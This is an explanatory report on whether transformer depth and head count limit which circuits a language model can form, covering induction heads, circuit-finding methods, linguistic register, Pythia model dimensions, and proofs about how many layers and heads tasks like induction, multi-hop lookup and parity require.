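# Whether the number of layers and attention heads determines which pattern-matching circuits a language model can form

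## Layers, attention heads, circuits and registers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing blocks called layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Engineers fix the number of layers and heads before training, and training then adjusts the numerical weights inside them. When a large model can do something that a smaller one cannot, a common explanation is that the smaller one has too few layers or heads to form the required mechanism. People can give this explanation for almost any ability, such as telling legal prose from casual chat and continuing each in the same style. Judging it requires some knowledge of what layers and heads contribute.

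### What layers and heads do

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one vector for each token position through to the output. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its number of coordinates is the model's width. Pythia-70M, the smallest in a family of research models from EleutherAI, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of 512, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

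A layer changes the residual stream only by adding to it. In the standard design the attention heads read the stream and add their results, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, reads the new total and adds its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

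Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and each bracket holds what one layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, where whatever a component writes stays for all later layers to read unless one of them erases it.

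The MLP works on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. At the word "bank", the MLP can use information about the word "river" three tokens earlier only if a head has already carried it over.

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can read from. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's size, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. A close match between query and key gives a large weight. The head then adds up the values, which hold the information to be copied, in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position.

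An attention head uses separate tables for where to look and what to copy, and Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in small trained models. A head that attends to "keep" earlier in the sentence can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", but it must then also raise the probability of "bay" after "in" and of "mind" after "at".

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output in its query, key or value, which is called composition. Elhage and colleagues point out that without composition, a two-layer model made only of attention heads would amount to a one-layer model with more heads. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can follow one another, and the number of heads in each layer limits how many different lookups can happen at each step.

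### The induction head

If each word in the string "Ada Byron met Ada" is one token, "Byron" is a fair guess for the next token because it followed "Ada" the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers make this guess with two heads in different layers.

The first-layer head attends, at every position, to the previous token. At "Byron", it copies the identity of "Ada" into the residual stream, which then encodes both the current token, "Byron", and the one before it, "Ada". The second-layer head is the induction head. At the final "Ada", it forms a query that matches any key encoding "Ada" as the previous token. The key at "Byron" matches because the second-layer head computes its keys from the residual stream after the first layer has written to it. The head therefore attends to "Byron", where the value encodes the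 token's own identity, and the head's output raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

A first-layer head cannot do this in the same way, because at "Byron" it can find only that token and its position. As expected, Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads in one-layer models, and later theory has made this limit precise. Because the rule works for any two tokens, they identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

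### Circuits, and how researchers establish them

The two heads and the link between them make up a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, consisting of some of its components and the connections that carry information between them, which together contribute to a particular behaviour. Some circuits are much bigger than the induction pair. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that one well-known circuit contains 26 attention heads. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands something to someone, this circuit fills in "Mary" as the recipient.

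Researchers establish a circuit by intervening on the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a reference value such as its average, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. For example, if an activation saved while the model read "The Louvre is in" shifts its answer to "The Colosseum is in" from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries the identity of the landmark (prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A circuit counts as faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it. As a control, *MechRL* (2026) also puts a random set of connections of the same size in the circuit's place and checks that it fails.

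The 26 heads are the ones that one model uses, and a model with fewer might still manage the task. Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that researchers typically don't claim a circuit is the smallest that would work. They also describe backup heads, which do little until someone ablates the head that normally performs the function, and then make up for much of the lost performance (about 70 per cent in one study). This redundancy makes the ablated head look less important than it is.

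### Register

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. Douglas Biber founded the modern study of registers, and the standard textbook is Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style*. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions, because two people are present and talking about their own affairs. A news report has few of these, since its writer addresses nobody in particular. Both registers use pronouns and nouns, but in different amounts. Very few registers have a word or construction that occurs nowhere else, so a model usually needs to combine weak evidence from many tokens to recognise a register, although a single word such as "hereinafter" can be strong evidence of a legal one.

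Dialect depends on the speaker's background, such as region or class, but one person can use many registers, depending on the occasion. Biber and Conrad use "genre" for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in language processing often say "genre" where linguists say "register". The paper's classes for web text include how-to instructions, discussion forums, opinion and song lyrics.

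Topic is the factor most likely to confound an experiment on register. Register can stay the same while the topic changes. Biber and Conrad print a conversation in which friends on their way to a restaurant move from a doctorate in Chicago to cinnamon sweets to the lights on a tree, using pronouns and questions frequently throughout. But contracts and chats also tend to be about different things, so an internal signal that seems to mark legal register may only be tracking words about courts and payments. Registers can also be defined broadly or narrowly, from academic prose as a whole to the methods sections of medical articles, so there is no fixed list of them for a model to learn.

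*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) popularized "register tokens" in image models. These are empty extra inputs that give the network spare room for internal computation, as *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains. They are unrelated to registers in the sense of varieties of language.

"Telling registers apart" can mean detecting a register or using it to predict the next word. Suppose a tenancy agreement and a chat between flatmates both reach the words "We will return the deposit", so the topic is the same. Register detection means that the model's activations at "deposit" differ in a way that marks one text as a contract and the other as a chat. Register-conditioned prediction means that this signal raises the probability of "within" (as in "within thirty days") in the agreement and "tmrw" in the chat. A model might form the signal without using it. It might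 also predict "tmrw" without any register signal if the flatmates had already written "deposit tmrw", because an induction head could copy the word.

### The argument from size

Smaller models fail at a behaviour because of their architecture if three premises are true: the behaviour appears only in models above some size, it needs a certain circuit, and models below that size lack the layers or heads that circuit requires.

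Ablating a circuit in a large model can show that this model depends on it, but not that the behaviour requires it, since a smaller model may produce much the same behaviour in another way. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues could not form induction heads, but 10 of the 12 heads in one of them copied earlier tokens to places where they seemed likely to fit. This is a cruder way of exploiting repetition, but it still helps the model predict text.

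Counting layers and attention heads partly tests the claim that small models have too few to form pattern-matching circuits. An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Pythia-70M has six layers of eight heads, or 48 heads in all. A shortage can only matter for circuits that need many successive steps or many heads, or when other computations already use the available layers and heads.

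Register detection in its simplest form does not seem to require a complex circuit. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the preceding tokens computes an average of their values. If the values record whether each token is a first-person pronoun, the average is the share of such pronouns in the text so far. Biber and Conrad use measures of this kind to distinguish conversation from news. Detecting features that span several tokens, such as questions or clause types, may take more layers, and using the result to change predictions may take still more.

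### Four readings of a size threshold

If the behaviour really is missing from the smaller model's test results, one possible reason is a representational limit, meaning that no setting of the weights in that architecture computes the function. The argument from size is right as it stands only if this is the reason, and in that case further training would not help.

In a training failure, suitable weights exist but training on the given data does not find them. Olsson and colleagues found that models abruptly acquire most of their ability to use earlier context between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. If they had stopped training a two-layer model after one billion tokens, it would have looked much like a model that could never implement an induction head.

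A smaller model may also lack a circuit because other uses of its limited width and parameters reduce prediction error more, even though the model could build the circuit and training could find it. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most attention heads did simple lookups and took no part in any substantial composition. The researchers guessed that a few induction heads had outcompeted some lookup heads, and that no other composed circuit had. Width is also scarce. By their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their output. If competition for capacity is the reason a circuit is missing, a small model might form it when trained on text where the circuit reduces prediction error more.

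Lastly, the threshold may be an artifact of the metric or of the search for the circuit. For example, a test might give credit only when a model reproduces a ten-token legal formula exactly. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time passes about 11 per cent of the trials, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time passes about 60 per cent. The score makes a modest improvement per token look like a new ability. Circuit searches can mislead too, because some kinds of patching miss components that work only in combination.

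### What changes between a small model and a large one

Comparing published models seldom shows directly which of these readings is right, because engineers change several things at once when they scale a model up. The Pythia family is better controlled than most because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every size on the same data in the same order. Its dimensions are listed below, with head size calculated as width divided by heads per layer.

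| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Size of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 128 |

Biderman and colleagues also report a size threshold. From a little before the halfway point of training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training data, while smaller models largely did not. Between the 1.4B and the 2.8B model, the number of layers rises from 24 to 32, the heads per layer double, the width grows by a quarter, the parameters roughly double, and each head gets smaller. Any of these changes could explain the threshold.

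The 410M and 1.4B Pythia models in the table have the same number of layers and heads, so a behaviour that only the larger one shows cannot be due to those numbers. The 1B model is larger than the 410M model but has fewer layers and fewer heads in total (128 against 384), so comparing the two tests whether depth and heads matter more than size. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so an MLP can use output only from heads in earlier layers. This limits comparisons with other model families.

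Comparisons within other model families have more confounds. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has 36 layers at 3 billion parameters but only 28 at 7 billion, according to the model list in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The same list records that the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2 were trained on a larger model's outputs (distillation), with 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens respectively. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model and 14 trillion for the 27B. Gemma 4, the current generation, also mixes two kinds of layer. Its smallest model has four layers with a limited attention window for every layer that can attend to the whole text, and the others have five, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

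## What theory proves about the number of layers

A mathematical proof can vary depth while holding everything else fixed, whereas published models that differ in depth usually differ in other ways too. A proof can also show that an architecture can't perform a task whatever its weights. Experiments can't show this, because training can fail even when suitable weights exist. The strongest such proof concerns the induction circuit.

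### Why one layer is not enough for induction

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. The paper measures a model's size as h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m the width, and p the number of bits used to store each number. It proves that a one-layer model that solves the task on every sequence of n tokens must have a size that grows at least in proportion to n, even if the vocabulary has only three symbols. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width and about log n bits of precision, so its size only has to grow in proportion to log n.

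The proof starts from a puzzle in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice doesn't know Bob's number and may send him one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in her string. For Bob to always be right, the message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so Alice would send the same message for two different strings. Bob would then answer wrongly for one of them if his number were a position where they differ.

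Now suppose that Alice and Bob share a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They build a sequence of 2k + 1 tokens from the symbols 0, 1 and "?". Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with 0s, except that he puts a "?" just before the bit he wants, and the sequence always ends in another "?". If Alice holds 101 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A 0 follows the earlier "?", so the correct induction output is 0, which is Alice's second bit.

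Bob could get his answer by running the model, but he doesn't have Alice's tokens. In a one-layer model, each key and value depends only on the token at its own position and on the position itself. Alice knows that the final token is "?", so she can compute her positions' contribution to each head's final output without knowing anything about Bob's. For each head, she sends him the weighted average of her values (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). Bob adds his own positions and finishes the computation. Alice's message has a length proportional to h × m × p and must be at least k bits long, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to k, and therefore to n.

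This argument fails for two layers. A first-layer head can copy each token's predecessor forward, as in the induction circuit. The second-layer key at each of Alice's positions then depends on the symbol that Bob put in front of it, so Alice can no longer summarize her half of the sequence by herself.

The theorem as it stands doesn't exclude exact induction over a few thousand tokens in one layer of ordinary dimensions. Take a single layer with 8 heads that each output 64 numbers, as in Pythia-70M, and store every number in 16 bits. In the paper's appendix, Alice rounds each number to 3p bits, here 48, so her message has 8 × 65 × 48 = 24,960 bits. The proof reaches a contradiction only if k is larger than that, which takes a sequence of almost 50,000 tokens. These constants are illustrative, since a tighter proof might let Alice round more coarsely. A real one-layer model probably fails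 on much shorter sequences, because the proof allows any functions for computing the queries, keys, values and final output, while a trained model has only matrices and a small MLP. That would fit the absence of induction heads in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined.

### How much depends on the details

The argument about messages depends on limited precision. In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) describes a task that a one-layer model of constant width can solve if each number may have about as many bits as the input has tokens, but not if the numbers have far fewer. Practical models store numbers in far fewer bits, so this exception is only theoretical. Kozachinskiy also proves, by a different method, that even with infinite precision a one-layer model can't stay small and still perform function composition, a two-step lookup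 closely related to induction.

How a task is set up can matter as much as the architecture. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer can return the k-th bit of a string when the last token is the number k. If the model instead answers at a blank token placed after k, an earlier proof shows that a small single layer can't do the lookup. When the model answers at k, the head's query can contain the position to look up. At a blank token, the query is the same whatever k is, and the impossibility proof relies on this.

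Still, the gap between one and two layers recurs in other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists nested brackets among the tasks that small one-layer models can't handle. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search, which follows arrows from point to point until it hits a dead end and then backs up. Their proofs, which they also wrote in the proof-checking language Lean, show that on a graph of N points with many arrows, one layer needs h × m × p to grow with N² just to find the next point. Two layers can run the whole search with h × m × p growing as N log N. This product counts the bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position. The extra layer reduces the width needed, but they claim no difference in parameters or running time.

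*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves a gap between the number of parameters that one-layer and two-layer models need. The task is to find the smallest value of a score over all pairs of input vectors. With two layers, each token first finds its best partner and the model then picks the best pair, so one head per layer is enough, and the number of parameters grows no faster than 1/ε for an error of ε. A one-layer model needs a very wide MLP to replace the missing stage. With one head of size 6 and 100 tokens, the paper's formula makes the number of parameters grow at least as fast as 1/ε to the power 11. With eight heads of size 64, the exponent is positive only when the input is longer than about 537 tokens. A shallow model can make up for a missing layer with more heads and greater width if the input is short enough.

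### Long chains of lookups need few layers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) extends induction to a chain of k lookups, called k-hop induction, in which each lookup starts where the last one ended. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

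A transformer can follow k hops with about log₂ k layers, rather than k, because it works on all positions at once. After the first two layers, every position can hold a pointer to the place where one hop leads. In the next layer, a head can follow that pointer and read the pointer stored there, which gives two hops. One more layer gives four hops, and another gives eight. The construction in the paper uses ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), with one head per layer and constant width, so six layers are enough for up to 31 hops.

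Trained models followed a similar pattern. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on tasks with up to 16 hops, using sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Six-layer models did well at every number of hops, five-layer models at up to 8, and four-layer models at up to 4. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the construction.

The proof that a transformer needs on the order of log k layers to follow k hops assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that a network of machines that each have little memory, and exchange messages between rounds of computation, needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. Sanford and colleagues show that these machines can simulate a transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a transformer that did k hops in far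 fewer than log k layers would refute the conjecture. The proof also requires k to grow as a power of the input length and width × heads to stay below k, so it sets no minimum number of layers for a chain of ten hops in a model with a width of 512.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a depth requirement without relying on a conjecture. The task is to compute a chain of L functions, each of which takes the previous result and part of a query. The input lists the last function first, so the tokens that describe it don't have access to the results it needs. A small model with L + 1 layers can solve this task, but a model with L layers can't if heads × head size × precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the input length. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, which every actual model exceeds. The theorem therefore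 establishes a gap between L and L + 1 layers for every fixed L when inputs are long enough, but it doesn't apply to any model that someone could build. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that an unconditional minimum number of layers for plain multi-hop reasoning seems to remain unproved. Existing proofs either use a harder task, as Chen, Peng and Wu did, or restrict how attention may work.

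In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) derives a minimum number of layers for what he calls the retrieval problem. An example is "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob", followed by the question of where Charlie lives. He assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it then picks up everything stored there. The stretch of the chain that a position has information about can then at most triple with each layer, so a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, or three layers for five steps. The bound is loose, since for a single step, which is ordinary induction, it gives a minimum of only one layer.

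Muşat argues from this minimum that new abilities in larger models can be real rather than artifacts of the metric. A task with a minimum depth would indeed produce a real threshold. But his formula rules out a six-layer model only when the chain is longer than 364 steps, so it can't account for an ability that first appears in a model with dozens of layers.

His experiments also show that a training failure can easily be mistaken for a lack of layers. He trained eight models at each depth from one to eight layers on three-step chains, with only the final token as the target, and all 64 failed. When the targets included every intermediate token, models learned chains of up to five steps, and tokens further along the chain needed more layers. The intermediate targets let training build the circuit one head at a time, starting with an induction head.

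### A task that needs one more layer at every step

In k-hop induction, each additional layer roughly doubles the number of hops a model can follow. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) presents a task on which each layer adds only one more step. C-RASP is a small programming language whose main operation counts how many tokens so far meet some condition. The condition can itself contain a count, and a program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. The paper proves that transformers with d layers that round their numbers to a fixed precision outside attention can recognize exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs of depth d.

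Checking that brackets are balanced, for example, takes two nested levels of counting. One level is enough to check that a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The second is needed to check that closing brackets don't outnumber opening ones at any point in the string, because the model must count the positions where they do.

The task that separates the depths is to recognize strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The string "aabbba", for example, has three blocks. A model with k + 1 layers can recognize strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, but a model with k layers can't. The proof relies on a limit of a single level of counting, which can't detect the order of tokens, apart from which one comes last. Yang and colleagues assume that a program with k levels could do the task. They fix the beginning and end of the string so that the innermost comparisons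 come out the same everywhere in the middle, which lets them remove one level. They repeat this until one level remains, then swap a run of a's with a run of b's in the middle. The counts stay the same, so the program must give the same answer, even though the string now has two more blocks.

The prediction was tested on models with one to ten layers, trained to predict which symbols could come next in a string. This version of the task needs two fewer layers than the string has blocks. The training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

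| Blocks in the string | Layers the theory requires | Accuracy with that many layers | Accuracy with one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 51% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| 7 | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| 8 | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| 9 | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| 11 | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| 12 | 10 | 62% | 27% |

The theorem is about what weights can represent, yet it predicted the depth that trained models needed well. For up to 11 blocks, models with the predicted depth reached at least 95 per cent accuracy, and models with one layer fewer always did clearly worse. At 12 blocks, something other than depth had begun to limit accuracy, perhaps the width or the training of deeper models. A model that is one layer short can still get three quarters of the strings right, because the theorem only rules out a perfect score on strings of every length.

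The trained models had no positional encoding, the information about token order that language models normally receive. Yang and colleagues used a different task to prove a similar hierarchy for models with common positional encodings, but they expected those models to show the limit only on extremely long inputs.

A one-layer transformer of this kind can do the simplest kind of register detection, because telling whether pronouns or nouns have been more frequent so far takes only one level of counting.

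### Depth and the length of the input

Some tasks need more layers as the input gets longer. One example is following five objects through a sequence of shuffles, because the model has to know the current arrangement at every point. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length. Adding width doesn't remove this limit if the width grows only polynomially with the input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of attention operations, and more width only provides more space for intermediate values.

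Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to handle any regular language on inputs of n tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Regular languages are a class of pattern-recognition tasks that includes the shuffles. The number of layers grows slowly with input length, from 29 for 64 tokens to 77 for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which is more than the formula yields with the rounding.) Some other construction might need fewer layers.

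They also trained models on the shuffling task and recorded the longest sequence on which each reached 95 per cent accuracy. In one series, they kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers. By their fitted curve, that length is about 23 tokens with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. In the other, they kept 6 layers and varied the width. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raises the length from about 23 tokens to about 30.

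Of the results so far, this is the best evidence that depth limits trained models at the depths published models have. The length that a model can handle grows gradually with depth, roughly doubling with every 4.8 additional layers. A benchmark made up only of 200-token sequences would still show a threshold at about 21 layers, because it tests only one length.

### What this means for models with dozens of layers

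All of these lower bounds concern exact answers on every possible input, or close approximations in the case of InfoFlow, whereas people judge language models by how often they are right. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) is unusual because it bounds the probability of error. Its result for function composition guarantees only that a single layer makes some errors, and it applies only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. A register circuit doesn't have to be right every time to be useful, since a model that recognizes legal prose 95 per cent of the time will predict most of it well.

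The bounds also apply only to a single pass through the model. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can solve their chain of functions if it can write down each intermediate result and read it back. A language model generating text can do the same with any intermediate result it can express in tokens. This helps less when a register signal has to influence the very next token.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find their two-layer search algorithm, but their proof assumes that the first layer is already in place, the starting weights are carefully chosen and the data is specially designed.

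Even the six layers of the smallest Pythia model are enough for 31-hop induction. Depth alone could explain why an ability first appears between 24 and 32 layers only if the ability required many dependent steps that the model couldn't shorten by working in parallel. Counting alternating blocks requires such steps in theory, but ordinary grammar is less likely to. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers whose depth grows in proportion to the levels of nesting in a grammar. The paper notes that people rarely nest phrases deeply, and it doesn't prove that fewer layers would fail.

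The theorems leave one way for depth to matter in a large model. They assume that the whole model is available for one task, but a circuit can use only the layers that come after its inputs are ready. Muşat traced an example in a 24-layer model that he trained on four-step chains. The two heads of the induction circuit formed in layers 14 and 21, and the heads for the remaining steps formed in layers 22, 23 and 24. The model learned the task, but its circuit reached the last layer, although two layers might have been enough by his lower bound. A fifth step would have required training to rearrange the circuit or combine steps.

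## What theory proves about the number of heads

Extra heads let a layer combine more separate readings of the same text, because the model adds up the heads' outputs, but they don't let the layer carry out more steps in a row. In 2026, researchers worked out exactly what each additional head contributes in the simplest kind of transformer, which has one layer and no MLP.

### One more head for each extra bit

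The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits. The input is the bits followed by a fixed "?" token, where the model gives its answer. The readout is linear, meaning the model answers 1 if a weighted sum of the output's coordinates is positive.

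This limit for parity holds at any width and any precision, so extra width can't make up for a missing head. The one-layer bound for induction is instead on the product of heads, width and precision, so a wide enough layer could satisfy it with a single head.

The proof for one head and two bits is short. The query always comes from the same "?" token, so the attention weight and value at each position depend only on the bit there. The final score is therefore N/D, where D is the sum of the attention weights and N is the sum of each weight multiplied by what its position contributes to the readout. D is positive because every attention weight is positive, so the sign of N decides the answer.

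N consists of a constant from the "?" token, a term that depends only on the first bit, and a term that depends only on the second. Adding up these terms for the four possible inputs gives

N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0)

because both sides contain exactly the same terms. To compute parity, the head would need a positive N for the inputs 01 and 10, and a zero or negative N for 00 and 11. The right side would then be positive and the left side would not, so no such head exists.

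With k heads, the score is a sum of k fractions. Multiplying it by all k denominators leaves its sign unchanged and produces a sum of products, each with k factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each product leaves out at least one of the k + 1 bits. We then add up the results for all possible inputs, with a plus sign for inputs that have an even number of 1s and a minus sign for the others. Flipping a bit that a product leaves out keeps the product's value the same but reverses the sign attached to it, so the terms cancel in pairs and the total is zero. A model that computed parity correctly would make the total negative.

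Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that if k heads can compute a yes-or-no function, they can do so with a width of at most 2k + 1, so any width beyond that is unnecessary. Almost all functions of n bits need far more heads than parity does, at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n², and 2ⁿ heads are enough for any function. The proof of the lower bound works by counting functions, so it doesn't identify a hard one. Nobody has yet named a natural function that needs exponentially many heads in this model.

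### What a single head can compute

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, give a general formula for what H heads can compute in a model of this kind. If x is the list of input bits, the score always has the form

S(x) = c + (A₁·x + b₁)/(C₁·x + d₁) + … + (A_H·x + b_H)/(C_H·x + d_H)

Each head contributes one fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear functions of the input bits. They are linear because a bit has only two possible values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The attention weight at a position is therefore a linear function of the bit there, and so is the weight multiplied by the value. Conversely, heads can produce any sum of such fractions, as long as the denominators stay positive and the coefficients meet some conditions on their signs.

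With one head, the score c + N/D has the same sign as cD + N, which is linear. One head can therefore compute all linear threshold functions, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold, and no other functions.

For functions that depend only on how many bits are 1, the number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from zero to n. "More than half" changes once and needs one head. "Between 5 and 20 out of 100" changes twice and needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs n. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, independently proved the same rule for a model without information about positions. No such simple rule holds for other functions. The number of heads needed is always at least the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the answer, which is a standard measure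 of difficulty, but it can be larger. Viswanathan and colleagues give a ten-bit function of degree two that needs at least three heads.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours from a single prompt, and the researchers had it formalize the results in Lean. The question came from an experiment on a one-layer model trained to do modular addition. A linear readout could barely recover parity from any single head's output but recovered it almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. According to the theorem, no single head can make parity linearly readable, because parity isn't a linear threshold function.

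### Two labels for text

The theorems can be applied to register cues, but the examples here assume that each input position already holds a clean yes-or-no cue. They aren't findings about language models.

Suppose that three positions record whether a text contains "hereinafter", "shall" and "lol". The cues have weights of 3, 1 and −4, and the text counts as legal if the weights of the cues it contains add up to more than 2. One head can compute this label with the score

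(3 × hereinafter + 1 × shall − 4 × lol − 2) / (1 + number of cues present)

A text with "hereinafter" and "shall" scores 2/3, so it counts as legal. A text with only "shall" and a text with all three cues each score −1/2, so neither counts as legal. The denominator changes the size of the score but not its sign. A list of 500 weighted cues would still need only one head.

Now take two other cues, formal wording and a casual topic, and a label that holds when exactly one of them is present. In effect, the label records whether the wording suits the topic. "The tenant shall remit the rent" gets it, and so does "gonna grab a pizza", but "the parties shall consume the pizza" doesn't. This is two-bit parity, so one head can't compute the label and two can. If c is the number of cues present, one suitable score is

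96/(c + 2) − 36/(c + 1) − 13

| Text | Formal wording | Casual topic | 96/(c + 2) | −36/(c + 1) | Score after subtracting 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gonna pay the rent" | no | no | 48 | −36 | −1 |
| "The tenant shall remit the rent" | yes | no | 32 | −18 | +1 |
| "gonna grab a pizza" | no | yes | 32 | −18 | +1 |
| "The parties shall consume the pizza" | yes | yes | 24 | −12 | −1 |

Each of the two heads reads a fixed number from the last position, and each cue present draws some of the head's attention away from that position. This attention falls at different rates in the two heads, so the sum of their outputs can rise and then fall as the number of cues grows, which a single head's output can't do.

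A model can need more heads to use a signal of formality than to detect it. Rajaraman and colleagues study a task in which the model must copy one of two words from the text, and the parity of k marker bits determines which one. The task takes exactly k + 1 heads. Suppose a text gives a person's full name and then a nickname, along with one marker that shows whether the text is formal. One head can detect the marker, but copying the full name in formal texts and the nickname in casual ones takes two heads if any word can serve as either name. The task is only this hard when the model must answer at a fixed final token. Hsu and Xu point out that, with one marker, the proof that one head is not enough no longer holds if the model answers at the marker itself.

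### How an MLP changes the count

The MLPs in real language models largely remove the limit in the example about wording and topic, because one head and two MLP neurons are enough to detect when exactly one cue is present. The head outputs the share of cues present, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. Each neuron is of a common type that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron receives the share, and the second receives the share minus 1/2. Subtracting twice the second neuron's output from the first's gives 0 with no cues, 1/2 with one and 0 with both.

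Hsu and Xu study a readout that is a polynomial instead of a weighted sum. They show that to compute the parity of n bits, the polynomial's degree times the number of heads must be at least n, and they construct models that reach this limit. For example, a single head with a degree-eight polynomial can compute eight-bit parity. They also note that one head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if its width or precision is high enough.

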